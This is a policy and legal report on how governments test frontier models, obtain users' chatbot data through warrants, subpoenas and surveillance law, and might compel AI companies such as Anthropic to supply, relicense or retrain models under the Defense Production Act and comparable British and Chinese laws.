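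Britain's AI Security Institute sits in a civilian ministry, but when the government renamed it in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up the country's own institute, according to LawAI.

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that good testing requires secret information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. Only an agency that tracks secret software flaws can tell whether a model has found a new one. A company can't solve this by hiring, because its staff may not be allowed to see the material.

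The argument makes a convincing case for involving intelligence officers in testing, but it doesn't show that their agency should decide which models are covered or be able to use a test version afterwards. Not every test requires classified information. The browser test given to Kimi K3 came from Carnegie Mellon University, and a simulated company network needs skilled engineers more than classified files. CAISI could run tests like these itself and call in the NSA for the rest, which is closer to what Ball and Frazier proposed.

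### The European Commission's power to evaluate

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether its provider is obeying the Act when the provider's documents aren't enough. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

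A company in Europe therefore knows what officials may ask for and what consequences it could face for refusing, whereas an American company has to guess at the consequences. The Commission also has no army or spy service, so it has much less use than the NSA for a model that can break into networks. EU member states do, and the Act exempts their military and national-security uses of AI.

The main weakness of the European power is that it may come too late. The Act mostly does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission may not be able to demand access until Europeans are already using the model. CAISI and the British institute can find a danger early enough to delay the release or warn the people who would have to repair their systems. With a model like Mythos, most of the value of testing comes from having those weeks before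 release. The Commission would also have trouble matching the Americans' classified knowledge, because the secrets belong to national governments, and the EU treaties let those governments withhold information they consider essential to their security.

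## When can a government obtain what people tell an AI system?

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and sometimes crimes they have committed, and the companies keep much of it. In the United States, police generally get a search warrant to read these conversations, but a subpoena is enough to get the name and payment details behind an account. Intelligence agencies can collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. A company can also report a user to the police on its own initiative.

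### From a subpoena to a warrant

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets out what the government needs before it can compel an online service to hand over customer data. The weakest instrument is a subpoena, a written demand that some agencies can issue without asking a judge. ABA Journal describes a man who sent a four-sentence email to a government prosecutor. Google then told him that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed his data, and men with badges later came to his door.

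A court order is somewhat stronger because a judge has to approve it, but it requires less evidence than a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how investigators used such an order to get 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, protected those records even though a phone company held them.

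To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that both prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under the 1986 Act, so the government should get a warrant for them. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have obtained warrants for user data from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. In its vaguer policy, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

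*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) explains that, on some readings of the Act, the government doesn't need a warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. The exception for opened content could cover nearly every chatbot conversation, because users read the replies within seconds. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that taking stored emails without a warrant is unconstitutional. Technology companies have generally followed that ruling nationwide, but it binds only the courts in four states. Pell and Salgado want Congress to require a warrant for all content.

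The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Constitution protects chatbot conversations. The closest ruling is *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), in which the Court held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they get a user's location history from Google. The Court rejected the government's argument that users give up their privacy by sharing data with a company. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think this reasoning extends to chat logs, although the ruling never mentions AI.

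In February, before *Chatrie*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not confidential communications with a lawyer, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy says it may disclose data to authorities, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That ruling concerned legal privilege rather than the need for a warrant, and *Chatrie* makes it harder to treat a privacy policy as consent to a search. Still, lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie warned that users may have a weaker claim if their data also passes through plug-ins or AI agents run by other companies.

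### A warrant for one account

*United States v. Kim*, a securities-fraud case in New York, shows how an ordinary warrant works. Prosecutors already had a defendant and wanted his ChatGPT records. Under OpenAI's policy, investigators can ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. The warrant must identify the account, the period and the categories of records. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger.

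Kim asked the court to block the warrant, arguing that it would expose his defence strategy. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. She then refused to block the warrant, but left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later.

A warrant for one account could yield four kinds of record:

- Conversations, including the user's prompts, the model's replies, and any files that either produced.
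- Account records, such as a name, email address, payment details, login sessions and internet addresses. A subpoena can get many of these without a warrant.
- Stored memory, meaning the notes that some chatbots keep about a user between conversations. These probably count as content, since they come from what the user typed.
- Safety flags, such as an automated warning, a reviewer's notes or the reason for a ban. OpenAI's published definitions don't mention these, so investigators would be wise to request them explicitly.

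Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen, but the company may keep its copy for longer. How long depends on the company, the type of account, its settings and the country. If the company erases its copy before a preservation request arrives, the government can't obtain that copy with a warrant. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory note drawn from it.

Courts can order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. Suarez and Mieczkowski write that the court later narrowed the order, but that the logs already preserved remained available as evidence. Users' privacy can therefore depend on a lawsuit to which they are not a party.

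### The first known warrant for prompts

In the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, investigators had prompts and needed a name, the reverse of the situation in *Kim*. They were looking for the administrator of several child-abuse websites. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT conversations, which had nothing to do with the crime. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 the agents obtained the warrant, which used this prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies to identify the account.

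*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI returned a spreadsheet of data in response to a warrant for the account behind a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited, since it is very unlikely that two people entered the same prompt and received the same long replies. But a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably find everyone who asked about abortion pills or a planned protest. Police have similarly demanded that Google identify everyone who searched for a particular address. Courts disagree about whether such "reverse warrants" are lawful, and as of May 2026 no federal court had issued a binding decision on one for chatbot data.

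OpenAI's policy offers some protection because it requires requests to identify the account "unambiguously". Google protected users more reliably by changing how it stored location history. Police had sent it large numbers of warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene, and after the change it could no longer answer them.

### National security letters and section 702

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. With one, it can obtain only limited information about a user's identity, which is less than it could get with a warrant, but the recipient often can't tell the user about the letter.

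Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is much broader, letting intelligence agencies compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general rules once a year, and agencies then choose the targets themselves. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to an official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect Americans' correspondence with targets, and the FBI can search the collected communications for Americans' messages without a warrant. It made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022.

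Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The court had approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. Companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits if they do. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress renews the law, the government will generally need a court order for each target. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. Civil-liberties groups want a warrant rule for searches of Americans' messages, which would not protect a ChatGPT user in Taiwan or Brazil.

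No public ruling settles whether Congress brought more AI companies under section 702 in 2024, when it widened the definition of a service provider to include businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The change may not matter much for chatbot companies, because the older definition already covered providers of electronic communication and remote computing services. If Pfefferkorn is right that AI companies provide one or both, the government could already have used section 702 against them. The wider definition probably matters more for businesses that only run the data centres.

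### Data held abroad

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it in another country. American authorities may therefore be able to obtain a European user's chats with a warrant. OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish subsidiary, and its policy is that non-Irish authorities must go through diplomatic channels and get an Irish order. That could lead to a legal conflict if an American court decided that the parent company controlled those users' data.

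The CLOUD Act also lets the United States sign agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies. Britain has such an agreement. Police elsewhere often have to ask the American government to obtain the data for them, which can be slow. OpenAI says it may answer a foreign order directly if the order is valid where it was issued and consistent with American law and human-rights principles.

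### How many requests the companies receive

OpenAI's figures for both account details and conversations rose about elevenfold in 18 months. The latest figures are from its *Trust & transparency* page. In July 2026, the newest report Anthropic listed covered the second half of 2025.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
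| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations it received, and Anthropic did so for both of the requests it received. These numbers are small for services with hundreds of millions of users, but police read chats more often than they suggest, because one request can cover several accounts and police also get conversations directly from suspects' phones.

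The table leaves out national-security demands, which American law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which publishes its figure after a delay, reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. Since both ranges start at zero, readers can't tell whether either company received any.

### When companies go to the police themselves

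A company may disclose data without an order if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI requires police who request data this way to explain why they can't wait for legal process. It disclosed data in only one of the ten emergency cases it reported for late 2025, so it evidently doesn't accept every claim of urgency.

Companies also report material they find themselves. American law requires them to tell a national clearinghouse about child sexual abuse material they discover, and the clearinghouse passes the reports to police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 160 times the number of government requests it received. American companies mostly set their own thresholds for reporting violent threats.

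OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police came under scrutiny after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers had examined it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. It explained to Canada's AI minister that it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. Edelson represents plaintiffs, so it has an interest in making the decision look bad.

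OpenAI later found that the shooter had a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. It changed its procedures and said it would refer the first account to police if it discovered that account today (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*). Sam Altman apologised. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September, arguing that it had a duty to warn police. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). She has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

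The case for a lower threshold is strong when trained reviewers have read the conversations and some are worried enough to want to call the police. An automatic duty to report every flagged account would be much harder to defend. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2026. Referring even one in a thousand would have sent police more than 11,000 names. Anthropic also reversed about a tenth of the bans that users appealed, so some of those names would have belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so lose a chance that it might persuade them to get help.

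Safety monitoring creates records that governments may seek. To catch someone planning an attack, a company has to scan conversations, keep the suspicious ones and let staff read them. The resulting file may be more useful to investigators than the chats alone, because it also records what the company suspected and when. Pfefferkorn says of stored data, "if you keep it, they will come". A company could keep less, or encrypt chats so that it can't read them, but dangerous users would then be much harder to detect. Deleting ordinary chats quickly and keeping seriously flagged ones longer seems a reasonable compromise, although police will most want the flagged chats.

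### Data that governments give to companies

Governments also share data with AI companies, as the Pentagon's 2025 contracts allow. A memorandum such as Britain's with Anthropic is normally only a statement of intent, so a ministry that wanted to give the company citizens' records would still need a lawful basis under data-protection law, and usually a separate contract setting out what the company may do with them.

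Those terms matter more once the public starts using the service. If a British ministry uses an American company's chatbot to answer benefit claimants, and the company controls the logs, an American court can order the company to produce the claimants' questions. The ministry could reduce this risk by running the model on its own servers and keeping the logs itself.

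## Can a government force a company to supply or alter a model?

In the United States, the president can almost certainly make an AI company serve the military before its other customers. It is much less certain that he could make the company drop its usage policy, and he probably couldn't make it retrain a model to stop refusing requests. His main tool would be the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the act's broadest powers as largely untested, so these predictions are partly guesses about how judges would react.

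### What the Defense Production Act contains

The act dates from the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, called titles, and three still apply. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and direct where goods and services go. Title III pays companies to produce more, through loans, subsidies and promises to buy. Title VII holds the definitions and several other powers, including one to collect information. Over the years Congress has stretched the meaning of "national defense" to include energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, concludes that the act covers AI. (Baker is a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.)

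Most uses of Title I are routine. The Pentagon puts a priority rating on about 300,000 orders a year, partly because ordinary federal purchasing is slow. A supplier has to fill a rated order before its unrated commercial ones. A prime contractor with a top-rated order can pass the rating down to its subcontractors, so an order addressed to Palantir could in principle reach Amazon and Anthropic.

Title I also contains a much broader power to "allocate" materials, services and facilities. Baker describes this wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government used the power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, but has barely used it since.

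A 2012 executive order divides these powers among six departments, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). The Pentagon has authority over water resources, while the Commerce Department has authority over everything not assigned to another department, presumably including AI. Commerce has let the Pentagon place priority-rated orders, but an order allocating AI services on special conditions would more naturally come from Commerce or the president.

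President Biden used the Defense Production Act on AI developers in October 2023, but only to get information. Executive Order 14110 required companies building the most powerful models to report their training runs, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It did not require them to hand over the weights. In January 2024, the administration announced that companies would start reporting their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The order has since been rescinded.

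The legal basis for Biden's order was apparently section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Republican officials and some industry groups objected that the act is about producing things, not restricting them. Bullock and colleagues are unconvinced, arguing that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as moulding its parts. They concede that the order was unusual. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys (the last one on AI was in 1994), whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely.

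A government lawyer might argue that a model's weights are also a "record" covered by section 705. That reading seems too broad, because the section exists to help officials administer the act, and an official who wants to know what a model can do needs test results more than a working copy.

### When does the act expire?

Most of the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress had earlier set the date at 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), but a stopgap funding bill extended it (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

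That explains how President Trump could invoke the act in October, after the old deadline. He used it to offer up to $150 million for producing more petrol and diesel. The money was offered under Title III, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), so it isn't evidence of whether the administration would compel a company that refused.

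A lapse would stop the government from placing new Title I orders, but it might not free a company from an existing one. The act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone points to a clause that keeps in force contracts and other obligations "entered into" before a lapse. A president could therefore sign an order against an AI company just before the deadline and argue that it remains in force. The company could reply that it never "entered into" the order, because the government imposed it.

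Congress may also narrow Title I. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031 but let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public-health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The new condition would be a modest obstacle in a dispute like Anthropic's because the president declares national emergencies himself, though he would have to explain what the emergency was and how an unrestricted chatbot would help address it.

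### First place in the queue

Suppose the Pentagon wants the same Claude as everyone else but wants its requests answered first. This could matter in a crisis, when commercial customers might be using most of the available computing power. The president can require that work on defence contracts "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". The government regularly uses this power, including for software and computing services.

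The act clearly covers performance under existing contracts, but a company could argue that it does not have to accept new ones. Baker finds the act less clear on this point, because the section first refers to performance "under" contracts and later to requiring their "acceptance". The Commerce Department's regulations generally require companies to accept rated orders, with some exceptions. An AI company that already sells to the government would have trouble finding an exception that applies.

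The government would very likely win. The company might not object much, since the act doesn't require it to sell below fair market value and protects it from damages if it breaks a commercial contract to fill a rated one. But priority over other customers wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the usage policy would still apply and the model would still refuse whatever it had refused before.

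### The same model without the usage policy

When Hegseth threatened to use the act in February 2026, he most likely wanted Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, which would leave the model's weights unchanged. To compel this, the government would probably rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary for national defence.

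The government's best argument is that a contract term isn't part of the product, just as a lorry is the same product whether or not the buyer has promised to keep it off the motorway. The government could also point out that Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for state customers, which makes it hard for the company to claim that those terms are an inseparable part of Claude.

Anthropic could answer that every version of the policy kept the two disputed bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It has never sold Claude without them, so the Pentagon would be demanding a service that doesn't exist. Anthropic could use this point under the Commerce regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), which lets a company reject a rated order if it is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or if the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established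 terms of sale or ...".

The regulation protects companies less than it appears to, because its exceptions apply only if Commerce doesn't direct otherwise. The administration could therefore remove them for a particular order. Bullock and colleagues add that the exception letting companies reject unfamiliar work comes from an agency's rules, not from the act, and doesn't bind a president who issues an executive order. The company would then have to base its case on the act.

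In court, a company could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress has granted a vast power unless the law says so clearly. The Supreme Court used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, as Rozenshtein notes. But the doctrine works best against an agency that claims a surprising power under an obscure clause. The Defense Production Act is openly meant for directing private industry, and its allocation clause is deliberately broad.

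A more modest argument might do better. Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the act requires him to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all. If that is right, Anthropic could ask why the Pentagon needs Claude in particular when OpenAI and others have agreed to "lawful" use. On a narrower reading, which follows the text Baker quotes, the findings are required only for controls on the civilian market, so an order about one buyer's contract terms wouldn't need them.

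Charlie Bullock considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. That seems right if the president or Commerce issues the order. The government's case would be weaker if the Pentagon alone placed a priority rating, because the regulation's exceptions would still apply.

The government might be able to bypass Anthropic by ordering Palantir to provide its service without enforcing Anthropic's usage policy. Palantir controls the platform on which the military uses Claude, and it has promised Anthropic that it will follow the policy. Under section 707 of the act, nobody is liable for damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Anthropic could still ask a judge to block the order, but it might have no claim for money against Palantir.

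If the Pentagon won this dispute, it would gain less than it might expect, because Claude would still refuse what it was trained to refuse.

### A model retrained to stop refusing

To remove those refusals, the government would have to make Anthropic train a different model. Its legal argument would start with the act's provision letting the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts "by any persons he finds to be capable of their performance". Anthropic is plainly capable of training Claude. The act's definition of "services" also includes the development of a critical technology item, which could describe retraining well.

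Some agencies have long read the act this broadly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security suggest on their websites that companies must accept orders even for things they don't normally make. The pandemic didn't settle whether they must. General Motors and Ford had no experience with ventilators, but they worked with companies that did, and officials seem to have resolved such questions case by case.

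The government could also argue that retraining models for the military is a service Anthropic already performs. Anthropic trains versions of Claude for government users, and its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon promised prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data. Anthropic would have to respond more narrowly that it has never trained a model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A judge could accept that distinction, but the government's argument makes the case less one-sided than it first appears.

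Anthropic would still have the stronger argument about the statute. Baker writes that if Congress meant to make companies produce things they don't ordinarily supply, that "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine would help Anthropic more here than in a dispute over contract terms, because the government would be claiming a power to redesign a company's main product. The act also excludes "contracts of employment" from its priority power. An order would bind Anthropic as a company, but it's hard to see how it could stop the engineers who know how to do the work from resigning.

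The company would also invoke the First Amendment, which protects people from having to express views they reject. If choosing what a model can output is an editorial decision, like choosing what a newspaper prints, then forcing the company to retrain the model is compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. But several justices doubted how far this protection extends, and legal scholars disagree about whether it covers model training. The government could answer that it wants a tool for its own classified network and that no member of the public would mistake the output for Anthropic's opinion. This is a serious argument because the harm of compelled speech usually comes from others hearing it.

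A court would probably refuse to enforce a retraining order, mainly because of the statute. Judges generally avoid constitutional questions when a statute can decide the case, so the free-speech issue might stay open even if Anthropic won. If the government won, it would depend on an unwilling company to train the model well, and officials might not notice poor work until the model failed in use.

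The government could try to avoid this by demanding the weights and doing the retraining itself, so that nobody would have to write anything against their will. But it would have to show that weights are "materials" it can allocate, and Anthropic would probably argue that taking them violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Baker expected such a claim in any serious lawsuit over the act and AI. He also expected companies to argue that the government had lost powers it hadn't used for decades.

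### The iPhone cases

The closest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt to make Apple unlock iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without the features that slow password guessing and can erase the phone after ten wrong guesses. It refused and asked the court to withdraw the order, arguing among other things that computer code is speech. A month later the FBI unlocked the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled.

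The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In a leading case from 1977, the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help police record the numbers a suspect dialled, with a kind of device the company already used in its own business. But in San Bernardino, the FBI wanted software that Apple had never made and considered dangerous.

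In a separate case about a locked iPhone, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, concluding that it wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Rozenshtein warns against reading too much into it. The All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies, so the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple.

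Still, the comparison shows that a company can benefit from refusing in public. Apple never had to write the software or win an appeal, because it held out until the FBI found another way in. The Pentagon also has alternatives to forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude, including rival models and open-weight models that it can retrain itself, and a judge might ask why it hasn't used them.

### Emergency powers and export controls

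Other American emergency laws are better suited to stopping a company from doing something than to compelling it to act. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president impose economic sanctions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Its power to "direct and compel" applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president could use the act to bar an American laboratory from serving a Chinese customer. The act would be a poor basis for ordering an American company to sell to the American military, because such a sale has no obvious foreign element.

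Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is an even worse fit. It allows the government to close or take over radio stations and certain electronic devices in a war or national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think the word "devices" might include computers and servers, but they consider the section unlikely to be used to oversee AI. A president who seized a data centre might get the weights stored there, but would also need people to run the system, and the section covers only equipment. Congress wrote it to control broadcasting in wartime, so judges would be suspicious of a claim that it covers language models.

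Export controls led Anthropic to disable its two strongest models in June 2026. The rules define "export" so broadly that showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one. They generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain, so they are of little use against an open-weight model after its release. They can't make a company supply anything, but a company that is losing most of its revenue may make major concessions if the government offers to lift the controls.

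### British notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government order a telecommunications operator to change its technology. A minister can give the operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the ability to help with surveillance warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. A senior judge who serves as a commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator can ask for a review. The operator must not reveal that the notice exists unless the minister agrees.

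Apple's experience shows how hard it is to keep such an order secret. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups anywhere in the world. Apple couldn't confirm this. Two weeks later it stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain, and it challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that handles complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to let the government keep even the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had backed down after American pressure. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users.

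An AI company that serves people in Britain probably counts as a telecommunications operator under the Investigatory Powers Act, because the definition covers services that help people create, manage or store communications. But a technical capability notice under the act wouldn't give a ministry priority access to a model, and it has no obvious bearing on a usage policy. It also seems a poor way to demand retraining, because the act refers to removing "electronic protection" from communications or data, and a model's refusal to help with a weapon doesn't protect anybody's messages. A minister could more plausibly use a notice to make a company build a tool for copying a suspect's chats as they happen.

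A less well-known power in the same act fits better. A national security notice can require an operator in the United Kingdom to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service work more securely or effectively. The government could argue that this covers priority access to a model, and that a company's usage policy doesn't override a legal duty. The company would answer that the required steps must be necessary and proportionate, and that a minister can't use a notice mainly to avoid a warrant. Forced retraining would be harder to justify, especially if the engineers and the weights were in California. The power also serves the intelligence agencies more than the army, so a defence ministry that wanted a model for targeting would need a different power.

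Anthropic could explain its position to the public, its staff and members of Congress while the Pentagon was threatening it. A company that receives a British notice can argue against it before officials and a closed tribunal, but secrecy rules prevent it from campaigning publicly. It may have to choose between complying quietly and withdrawing a product without saying why.

### China's intelligence law

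Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. People who obstruct them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

Priority access is the easiest of the demands to find in the text. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition an organisation's vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, or use them before others do, and provides for payment. It doesn't mention computing power or AI models, but an agency could use the general duty to assist to demand them.

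A usage policy would give a Chinese developer little protection, because Article 7 makes no exception for private contracts. The general duty to "assist" has no clear upper limit, so it could also cover retraining. In its defence, a company could cite the words "in accordance with the law" and another article that requires agencies to respect the lawful rights of organisations. Foreign lawyers disagree about how much the vague wording adds to powers the agencies already had. Their disagreement may matter little in practice, since Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and suing an intelligence agency would be very risky for a company. The company would very probably comply with all three demands.

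The law covers intelligence work, though, not every army purchase. Chinese agencies also have less need to compel anyone to alter a model, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. An agency with its own engineers can remove the refusals itself.

### Why an unused power still works as a threat

Hegseth could benefit from the Defense Production Act without invoking it. Baker observed in 2021 that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. His example was a friendly one, in which the Biden administration prepared companies in advance for the act's use, consulted them about vaccine production, and got most of what it wanted without using the allocation power. A hostile threat works similarly, except that the company is thinking about what it could lose.

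If Anthropic had received a formal order, ignoring it would have risked criminal penalties, so the company would most likely have complied under protest and asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Complying for even those few days could be irreversible if the agency copied the model's weights, whereas a usage policy removed from a contract could be restored. Executives also have to think about customers and investors, who may leave long before a court rules.

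Uncertainty about the law adds to the pressure. A company with a 60% chance of winning in court may still prefer to give up one clause in one contract, because losing could establish a government power over its whole industry. The government also has a reason to avoid a ruling, since losing would show every company that its power is more limited than it seemed. Both sides can therefore do better by settling privately, and the public may never learn what the law allows.

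But such a threat has limits. Hegseth was also threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge would surely ask why the government couldn't do without a product it considered too dangerous to buy. Anthropic refused his terms despite the threat. Other companies had reportedly agreed to similar terms before he mentioned the act to Anthropic, so their consent is poor evidence that the threat worked. A threat like this may have more effect on a smaller developer, which can't afford months of litigation and might never tell anyone about it.

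## What does the law forbid when the user is a security agency?

A company that accepts an "any lawful use" term gives up its usage policy, so the contract forbids only what the law forbids. American law forbids some military uses of a model, such as choosing civilians as targets. It doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets, and it may not stop an intelligence agency from buying location data on a million residents and having a model write a profile of each one.

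### What "any lawful use" means

Hegseth made the term department policy on 9 January 2026. In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), he gave the under secretary in charge of purchasing 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memorandum also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

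The memorandum doesn't define "lawful". The word certainly covers the Constitution, statutes and treaties in force, but it's less clear whether it covers internal rules. A Pentagon directive binds officials as an order, yet the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval, and outsiders usually can't enforce it in court. A contract could refer to the law as it stood on the day of signing, but the memorandum doesn't require that. Without such a clause, the permission would presumably widen whenever the government relaxed a rule.

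An agency's lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is lawful. A court can overrule them, but only if somebody with a right to sue finds out about the use. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their messages. For secret work, "any lawful use" therefore comes close to meaning any use the agency's lawyers have approved.

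The memorandum also makes internal rules easier to set aside. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which include most of the Pentagon's rules on AI. Emil Michael's office is in charge of the board.

### Laws that exempt security agencies

Several new AI-specific laws and rules contain a national-security exemption, which excludes military, defence or intelligence activity. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work.

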